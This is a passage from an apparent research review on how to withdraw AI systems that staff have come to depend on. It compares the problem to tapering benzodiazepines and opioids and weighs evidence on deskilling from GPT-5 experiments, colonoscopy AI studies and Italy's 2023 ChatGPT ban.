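The paper's other results also suggest that illness explains part of the gap. Among people not taking opioids, deaths were about 2 percentage points higher in those who stopped benzodiazepines, but non-fatal overdoses were only 0.1 points higher and suicide attempts barely differed. If withdrawal or a switch to street drugs had caused most of the extra deaths, overdoses would probably have risen more. Patients who spend their last weeks in hospital may also stop collecting prescriptions, and the records would then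 show that they stopped the drug and died.

The guideline's counter-evidence is also weak. It cites a trial of an educational programme in which none of 303 patients had a major adverse event. But at the death rate Maust and colleagues found in people who stayed on the drug, about five of them would have died within six months anyway. The trial must therefore have attracted healthier people or missed some of the harm, and its researchers could interview only participants who completed it.

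It remains unclear whether stopping benzodiazepines raises the risk of death. The study gives reason to doubt that stopping makes long-term users safer within a year. It provides no evidence on whether they should stop gradually or at once.

### How advice turned into deadlines

In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to think carefully before raising an opioid dose above 50 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent a day, and to avoid going above 90. Some American states turned this into strict limits for everyone, a few as low as 30 milligrams, according to *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*. Patients who had taken higher doses for years were suddenly over the limit. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review, blames this rigid use of the guideline for abrupt tapers, suicides, illicit opioid use and doctors ending patients' care.

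The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2019) issued a warning on 9 April after receiving reports of serious harm in dependent patients whose opioids were suddenly stopped or sharply reduced. The reports described severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, distress and suicide. The FDA changed the drugs' prescribing information and told doctors not to stop opioids abruptly in dependent patients. Such reports show that the harm occurs, but not how often, because they don't count the patients who stopped without trouble.

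Oregon went further than a dose limit. In 2015 it told the organisations that run its Medicaid plan, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to take pain patients off long-term opioids by the end of 2016. It then extended the deadline by a year, according to The Lund Report's *HERC Revises Guideline for Weaning Off Opioids with More Comprehensive Plan* (2016). Under the revised rule from the state's Health Evidence Review Commission (HERC, 2016), each patient with back or spine pain needed a tapering plan by January 2017 that included non-drug treatment and a quit date no later than 1 January 2018.

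After that date, HERC (2018) discussed a search that had found no evidence on how long an opioid taper should last. Meanwhile, the state was considering a wider policy on chronic pain. The Stanford pain specialist Sean Mackey objected in *Flawed proposed Oregon opioid policy opposes CDC guideline, creates risks* that forced tapering contradicted CDC and FDA advice.

In May 2019 the commission voted unanimously to drop the tapering requirement for back and neck pain, according to Oregon Health Authority's *HERC removes OHP opioid tapering requirement for neck and back pain* (2019). Pain News Network's *Oregon Drops Opioid Tapering Plan* reported that the commission also said a taper that was going badly should stop without consequences for the patient or the prescriber. The reversal shows that the state fixed an end date without knowing how long a safe taper takes, though not how many people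 the deadline harmed. A regulator could easily make the same mistake with an AI system, and the Pentagon missed a deadline for removing one.

### Chosen and imposed tapers

Much of the encouraging evidence on tapering comes from people who agreed to it. *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy* notes that patients tolerated cuts of about 10 per cent a week when they had volunteered and specialist teams monitored them closely. *The Impact of Nonpharmacological Interventions on Opioid Use for Chronic Noncancer Pain* summarises a randomised trial in which 29 per cent of people offered an educational programme had stopped opioids after a year, compared with 7 per cent of those who received usual care, and the programme group's pain was no worse.

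These results cannot show how much the patients' willingness mattered, because the volunteers also had more help than most patients get. Agnoli and colleagues could not separate tapers that patients chose from those imposed on them, though they cite evidence that doctors start most tapers. Nobody has good evidence on how patients forced to taper would do with the same support as the volunteers.

An organisation ordered to withdraw an AI system is like a patient forced to stop a drug, so it should not expect the results seen in patients who chose to stop. Its managers cannot choose whether to withdraw, but they can still provide training and extra staff. They should also watch for the organisation dropping customers, as doctors may end patients' care. For example, a bank that cannot check payments by hand may close the accounts of customers who seem risky, which would make its backlog look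 better while harming those customers.

A limit on opioid doses is meant to protect the patient, so a taper that leaves the patient suicidal has failed at its purpose. An order to remove an AI system may instead be meant to protect other people, such as those whose records the system leaks. In that case, hardship for the bank's staff would be a poor reason to delay the removal, but harm to its customers might be a good one.

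### When to pause or go back

The benzodiazepine guideline and the FDA's warning set out similar rules for adjusting a taper as it goes along.

| | Benzodiazepines (Brunner and colleagues) | Opioids (FDA) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each cut | Usually 5 to 10% | No more than 10 to 25% |
| Time between cuts | 2 to 4 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Upper limit | Typically 25% every 2 weeks | As above |
| If serious symptoms appear | Slow down or pause; in a few cases return to the previous dose until they settle | Pause and, if necessary, return to the previous dose; once the patient is stable, taper more slowly |

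With benzodiazepines, doctors should check the patient at every dose cut and consider smaller or less frequent cuts near the end of the withdrawal. For someone who has taken a high dose for more than a year, the guideline suggests a first cut of about 5 per cent, then 5 to 10 per cent every six to eight weeks. Stopping completely would take almost a year and a half if a tenth of the original dose were cut every eight weeks. If the patient cannot tolerate further cuts, staying on a lower dose is acceptable.

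These numbers come mostly from the judgement of experienced clinicians. Only three of the guideline's recommendations rest on studies, all of low quality. *Toward clarifying ASAM’s inpatient and residential benzodiazepine tapering recommendations* (Blazes, Leung and colleagues, 2026) supports most of the guideline but raises the concern that doctors could misread the guideline's advice on tapering in hospital and harm patients.

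A hospital withdrawing an AI system could copy the procedure, though it has no reason to copy the percentages. It might take the system off one type of scan at a time and, before each further step, check how many urgent reports were late. If that number passed a limit set in advance, the hospital would pause. If pausing did not help, it would restore the AI only for the type of scan it was most recently taken off, then continue in smaller steps. Every pause prolongs exposure to the system, so the hospital should decide beforehand how long a pause may last.

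If the hospital has been ordered to stop using the AI system, it may have no right to pause or reverse the taper. Before the taper starts, it should ask the regulator or court to permit both in the order. If they refuse, it needs somewhere else to send urgent scans before starting the taper.

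## Experiments that take AI or automation away

Taking a chatbot away from someone halfway through a maths exercise does little harm, so researchers can randomly assign people to lose AI assistance, which they could not do with benzodiazepines. Most of these experiments compare people who lost an assistant with people who never had one. This shows whether people have become dependent, and a hospital cannot make the comparison itself. Hardly any experiments compare different ways of taking the assistance away.

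### Losing GPT-5 without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

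| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: lost GPT-5 / never had it | Skipped: lost GPT-5 / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-percentage-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. In all, the exclusions removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

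The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI, so that both groups' screens changed. The exclusions then removed about 12 per cent of each group. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The overall difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

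The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. People could use GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three alone. Here the differences in both solving and skipping were larger than chance would readily explain.

The control groups had practised unaided on every problem, while many people in the AI groups had not. Part of the gap is therefore learning that the AI users missed rather than ability they lost. In this respect, they are more like trainee radiologists than radiologists who read scans for 20 years before the AI arrived.

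### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had mainly used GPT-5.

| Main use | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had GPT-5 | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, probably because copying 11 answers gives almost no practice. Liu and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. And people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can manage.

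But the participants chose how to use GPT-5, so the table does not show that asking for answers caused the low scores. A bored or tired person might ask for answers and later skip problems, and would have skipped them without AI too. All four groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but a test that short is a poor measure of patience.

The 37 people who reported not using GPT-5 had practised unaided, like the control group, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. AI use can hardly explain this gap, since neither group used it. The people who turned the offer down were probably better at fractions or more motivated, which suggests that those who asked for answers were, on average, less able or less motivated.

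Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, come closer to testing the cause. Their 704 participants also practised fractions, and those with AI had an assistant that gave general guidance unless they asked for a full answer. Between problems, some randomly chosen participants saw a message describing how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their skills. The messages cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53 per cent and raised the odds of success in a later unaided test by 51 per cent. If people would otherwise have got half the test right, they would now get about 60 per cent right. A reward scheme that gave 10 points for a correct answer reached with little or no help, and 1 point for one copied from the assistant, had no detectable effect.

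The messages may also have made people try harder in the test, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking for answers, though it does avoid self-selection. A bank with a few months before a deadline could cheaply try something similar by showing each fraud analyst how often they accept the AI's verdict without first forming their own.

### Students, programmers and lawyers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 school students. The experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, others used a tutor version that gave hints instead of solutions,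 and a third group had no AI.

Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary version and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. After losing access, students who had used the ordinary version got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. Those who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss even though their practice grades had risen far more, so a large boost from AI need not mean a large drop when it is withdrawn.

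Some experiments have found benefits that last after the AI is taken away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI. Those given AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in unaided tests, and the gain was still there a week later. Students who had used AI to explain concepts also wrote better essays without it a week later, whereas those who had used it to write for them lost their gains in essay quality once it was gone. The students had again chosen how to use the AI, so this second comparison was not randomised.

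Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without AI. Everyone then answered questions without AI. Cruces and colleagues found no evidence that earlier AI use had done harm, and people with less education did modestly better if they had used it. But the questions were about the same problem, so people who had used AI could draw on what it had told them. Liu and colleagues set a harder test by giving participants new problems.

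In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, described by Riva and colleagues, 52 professional software developers spent 35 minutes learning a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI help averaged about 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without it.

The most relevant trial for organisations followed people doing their usual job for three months. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). A random two-thirds received an AI drafting assistant, and the rest had to wait until the study ended (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). After 90 days, the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI.

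The lawyers who had been using AI did better in this unaided review than those who had not, by 0.32 standard deviations according to the newsletter The Signal. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, the advantage was 0.45, which put the average AI user ahead of about two-thirds of comparable lawyers who had not used it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their results split, with more strong scores and more weak ones.

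This is encouraging for an organisation with experienced staff, because three months of AI use did not leave experienced lawyers worse at the work tested. But the trial tested document review, which lawyers practise whenever they check an AI's draft, and not whether they could still write a good draft from scratch. Only 91 of the 133 participants completed every part of the trial, and Google paid for the study and supplied the tool. The finding on juniors is especially weak because it rests on 24 people, only seven of whom had worked without AI, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026).

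### Judging readiness from assisted results

A manager who has to withdraw an AI system will usually have plenty of records of how well staff work with it, and may want to use them to predict how well staff will work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such predictions are.

Researchers gave 124 people with university degrees logic puzzles in which rules determined the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which two of the three groups could request help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object but lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point.

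Wu and colleagues used people's results from the middle phase to predict their results in the last. For people who had requested help, the prediction was 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute too high, or about 6 per cent of what they actually achieved. For everyone else, it was slightly too low. Even the group with the cheapest help averaged fewer than seven requests each, so a system that drafts most of a department's reports could distort the estimate much more.

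People chose whether to ask the AI for help, so the 6 per cent does not measure harm done by the AI. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives weaker evidence of harm. People without AI improved by 1.95 objects a minute from the first phase to the last, and people offered cheap help improved by 1.32, but the difference could be due to chance.

In the last phase, the people who had been offered cheap help were as accurate as the others but slower, averaging 112 seconds a puzzle against 92 for those who had never had AI. A team that slowed down this much would complete about 18 per cent less work in a day. A bank that checked only whether its analysts still made the right decisions would miss the slowdown and would not anticipate the resulting backlog.

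Good results with AI may be a sign that people will do worse without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board game experiment in which people who scored higher with AI tended to score lower without it. The correlation was modest, at −0.31 among 97 people. One possible reason is that the people who scored highest with AI let it do most of the thinking.

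A test is a more reliable way to judge whether staff are ready than asking them whether they feel ready. After playing without AI, people who had previously used it rated their own success higher than the comparison group rated its own, although they had no reliable advantage. The school students in Bastani and colleagues' study also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

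Ranking staff by how much AI has improved their work could also mislead a manager. Among the patent lawyers, AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors', but the juniors showed no average gain in the unaided review. A readiness test like the one for ventilator patients is a safer guide, provided it records speed as well as errors.

### Fading help compared with constant help

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned skilled workers to lose an AI system either gradually or all at once. The patent-lawyer trial could have included such a comparison if the firms had phased the assistant out for half of its users at the end. For now, the closest evidence comes from training.

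Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, taught chest compressions to 60 people, mostly medical students, but only 24 took part in the comparison of fading support with constant support. The support was visual and physical guidance and did not involve a language model. A headset displayed a coloured ring on the chest of a training dummy to show whether compressions were too deep, too shallow, too fast or too slow. The dummy's chest also changed its resistance to steer the learner's hands.

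Twelve people had full support for all three rounds of training. The other 12 started with full support, which faded after the first round. In the second round, the ring appeared only when they went clearly wrong, and the physical guidance was weaker. In the third, they had only brief warnings. Both groups then took two tests with no support, the second 30 days after the first.

| | Full support throughout | Faded support |
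|---|---|---|
| Correct depth, just after training | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| Correct rate, just after training | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Correct depth, after 30 days | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Correct rate, after 30 days | 77.9% | 79.7% |

The first group in effect had an abrupt withdrawal and the second a taper. The abrupt group did better at first but lost more than twice as much accuracy over the following month, and the tapered group ended up slightly ahead. All four differences were statistically significant after adjustment for performance before training, but they were small, and with 12 people in each group, a repeat of the study could easily give a different result.

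If the pattern holds elsewhere, first-day results are a poor basis for choosing between abrupt and gradual withdrawal. But the first day matters more in a hospital than in a classroom, because real patients need care. Dong and colleagues recommend that devices guiding people through real resuscitations give constant support, and that guidance fade only in training that prepares people to work without it.

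The comparison with AI at work is also loose. These learners were acquiring a skill for the first time, and they did every compression themselves, with or without guidance. An AI system that drafts scan reports does part of the radiologist's work, so withdrawing it gradually would give radiologists more practice as well as less advice.

Fading can also be unpopular and hard to control. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared an AI tutor that reduced its help as learners succeeded with one that answered on request, and learners found the fading tutor more frustrating. The fading tutor relied on learners answering its questions to decide how much help to give, but they resolved the first question in their next message only 37 per cent of the time. If an organisation reduces AI help as staff show they are ready, it needs a measure of readiness that staff cannot ignore.

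### Pilots with less automation

Airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising automation and, unlike most participants in the AI experiments, they are experts. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

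The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

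These pilots kept their manual control skills better than Bainbridge had feared, but her worry about losing track of the state of the process looks better founded. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost because of automation.

Nearly all the work in a radiology department or a fraud team is the kind that caused the pilots trouble. A test before withdrawal should therefore include unusual cases and problems that staff have to notice without a prompt. Someone who still remembers every step of the routine may fail at both. The link with mind-wandering suggests that how people supervise a system while they have it also matters. An analyst who makes a private guess before looking at the AI's output may keep more skill than one who waits for an alert, though the study of pilots did not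 test such habits.

### Lost skill or lost patience

A person who does worse after losing AI may have become less able to do the work or less willing to try. Liu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. If the people who lost GPT-5 had skipped no more problems than the control groups, and had solved the extra problems at the same rate as those they attempted, the gap in solved problems would have shrunk by about two-fifths in each experiment. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers. Across the three experiments, the people who lost GPT-5 got 71, 79 and 83 per cent of the problems they attempted right, compared with 83, 83 and 90 per cent in the control groups. Some of the wrong answers may have been careless guesses, so being less willing to try could account for more than two-fifths of the gap.

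The drop may also be partly temporary. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing GPT-5, and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested how accurately people judged whether information was true before, during and after a conversation with a chatbot. Over the four weeks of the study, their accuracy immediately after losing the chatbot's help declined more steeply than their accuracy at the start of a session. A lasting loss of skill alone should have reduced both by similar amounts. Part of the decline therefore looks more like a discontinuation symptom, although tiredness late in a session could have contributed.

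In most of these experiments, people who were learning or had no special training used AI for only minutes. Years of use could do much more damage. Endoscopists did worse without AI after months of routine use, which might be an early sign of this. But experts might lose less than novices, as the senior patent lawyers did, or recover faster because they are relearning a skill.

The stakes were also low. Liu and colleagues paid people a few dollars for about 15 minutes, whether or not their answers were right, so giving up on a fraction problem was reasonable. A radiologist is unlikely to skip a scan because it is tedious, so a hospital should expect less skipping than these experiments found and watch more closely for mistakes in the scans its staff do read.

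## Workplaces observed when AI was unavailable

Doctors, programmers and office workers who routinely used AI in their jobs have temporarily had to work without it because it was switched off on certain days for a trial, a regulator blocked it or a supplier's systems failed. Unlike laboratory experiments, these episodes involve real work, but other things usually changed at the same time, so the effect of losing AI is harder to isolate.

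### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can analyse the live video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to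 give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

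The larger trial randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI, but this comparison was not randomised. Both sets of examinations took place without AI and were grouped by date, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline.

### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed time to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been no busier overall, since these patients replaced people coming for screening. However, patients from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent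 looking, so they could not check whether anyone had started to rush.

Chance may also explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, of 12.1 percentage points, and the centres with the lowest initial rates had the smallest falls. An unusually high rate over three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

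The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The rate for the five female doctors, who did about a quarter of the examinations, fell from 37.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 per cent to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. If the five women had kept their old rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason AI would affect women's skills more than men's, so this pattern may reflect the centres where they worked or the patients they saw.

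On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, a higher rate than on AI-free days but lower than before the AI was introduced. Randomised trials suggest that AI should have raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either a change in the patients or a loss of vigilance that the AI only partly made up for would explain why detection was low on both kinds of day. The gap between the AI days and the period before AI could also be due to chance.

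The fall, whatever its cause, did not show up in the most dangerous growths. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight afterwards. Such growths are too rare for the study to rule out harm, but the figures show no sign of it.

The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". Later, in a reply to letters about the study, they called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real. This more cautious description fits the evidence better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also treats the study as an early signal and adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

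One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argues that doctors may shift their attention when a tool reliably does part of a task. For example, they might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This shift becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to maintain the skills it needs when AI is unavailable. The letter recommends measuring performance separately with and without AI and, much as Bainbridge did for industrial operators, scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Both are worth doing even if the Polish result was due to chance.

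### Norway and Japan

The Polish doctors went without AI only on some days. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when AI was removed altogether. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

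| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the AI was no longer available, neither group did significantly better or worse than before it was introduced. The less experienced group's rate appeared to improve from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, largely because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The improvement almost vanished once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

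The trial makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times their odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 per cent to about 23. The effect on less experienced doctors is harder to assess because they were still learning. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and improvement over that time could have hidden some damage from the AI.

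Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once AI is permanently withdrawn. In Poland, a doctor who had grown used to waiting for AI's markers might still have waited for one the next day, when AI was unavailable. In Norway, the doctors had time to return to their old habits. The Norwegian figures are also averages over months, so they might not show a drop in performance in the first two weeks.

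The difference may have other causes. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the fall in the Polish study may have been mostly in small growths. Experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI. Perhaps they took little notice of it, so working without it made little difference to them.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate started at 25 per cent or higher kept improving without AI, and the others stayed much the same. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. As in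 Norway, three years of ordinary practice could have offset some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Patients were not assigned at random, however, so the rooms without AI may also have received more people with serious disease. If the letter is right, a hospital that judged a withdrawal by its adenoma detection rate alone could see the rate fall and conclude that patients were worse off when they were actually better off.

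A hospital halfway through a taper is much like the Polish centres, with AI on some days and not on others. If Pedersen and colleagues are right about the decline at the Polish centres, a taper could keep doctors in their weakest state until it ended, and an abrupt stop would get them through it sooner. But the Japanese centre also used AI for only some patients, for three years, without any decline. The evidence is too limited to count against tapers in general, but it is a reason to measure how well doctors do on the AI-free days of a taper and to shorten it if they are not improving.

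If unaided performance does recover, a hospital could also easily overestimate what it will lose by withdrawing AI. The obvious estimate compares results with and without AI while the hospital is still using it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this comparison may exaggerate the AI's benefit, because the doctors in the group without AI are also influenced by it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. The block began suddenly and on the same day for everyone, so it is one of the clearest examples of abrupt withdrawal outside a laboratory.

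Three analyses have used it to study software developers, drawing on public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. All three compare the change in Italy with the change over the same days in neighbouring or similar countries. If French developers also slowed down before Easter, for example, the comparison subtracts that from the Italian slowdown.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is the earliest analysis of the ban, published while it was still in force. Its main measure was releases, finished versions of a program that others can download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 per cent published a release on a typical day. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. There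 was no clear difference over the next three working days.

This result is fragile because it was the only clear fall among the eight comparisons Kreitmeir and Raschky made, which covered four measures of activity in two groups of developers. They also found that soon after the ban there was a rise in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, software that hides where a user is. They suspected that developers had lost time finding ways round the ban.

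Their later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaces the earlier one and reaches a different conclusion. With a larger sample, they found no general effect on experienced developers, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. In the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day and the quality of their work rose, though the effect then shrank.

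ChatGPT's mistakes may explain this. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study of its answers to 517 programming questions, which found that 52 per cent were wrong and that users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. A beginner who stops pasting in faulty code no longer has to spend hours debugging it.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed developers from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4 per cent, with the largest effect among less experienced developers. Developers also used programming languages that were new to them 8.4 per cent less, which the researchers took as a sign that they were learning less. When ChatGPT came back, developers did 9.6 per cent more knowledge-sharing work, such as reviewing one another's code and discussing problems.

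| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Days of the ban studied | First five or so working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a developer published a release that day | Whether a developer produced anything that day | New projects, code changes and proposed changes, added together |
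| Main result | Half as many releases for two days, then no clear difference | More output from the less experienced, little change for others | 6.4% less output, mostly from the less experienced |

### Why the Italian results differ

The main reason is probably the short period studied. A programmer who loses an AI assistant on Monday can spend the week finishing work already under way. The loss may only become visible when the next unfamiliar job comes up and there is no assistant to explain it. Bonabi and colleagues similarly argue that software takes shape over repeated rounds of design, coding and testing, which a study of a few days cannot capture. The first week of the ban also ran into Easter.

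The measures differ as well. The 2024 paper measured whether a developer had done anything on a given day. A developer who goes from making ten changes every other day to making one small change every day is active on twice as many days but makes a fifth as many changes. The 2024 measure would show an improvement and the measure Bonabi and colleagues used would show a large fall, and both would be accurate. Counting releases differs from both, because a developer can delay a release for two days without doing any less work.

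The researchers also grouped the developers differently. The 2023 paper compared developers with and without an employer, while the later papers compared levels of experience. Even within the 2023 paper, the fall was clearest among people with old accounts, who were presumably experienced, and people with few followers, who perhaps were not.

The four-week result is more useful to an organisation planning a withdrawal because it covers the period in which a backlog would build up. A manager who looked only at the first few days might conclude that nobody had needed the AI.

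These figures are averages over every developer in the sample, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of Italian developers were using it and the ban did not affect the rest, an average fall of 6.4 per cent would mean about 26 per cent among users. Nobody knows the true share. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote at the time that there were no reliable data on how widely people used it for work.

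The ChatGPT that Italy banned was also a weak tool by present standards. It answered questions in a chat window, and programmers had to copy the code out and make it run. Developers can now hand an AI agent a whole task and review the result, so losing the agent would leave them with much more work to do themselves. The ban covered only one product. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, stayed available, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard, so part of the response in Italy was to switch tools. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether switching or evasion had distorted their estimates and judged that neither had done so to any important degree, but a ban on all AI coding tools would still have been a much harder test.

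### Ten people without chatbots for four days

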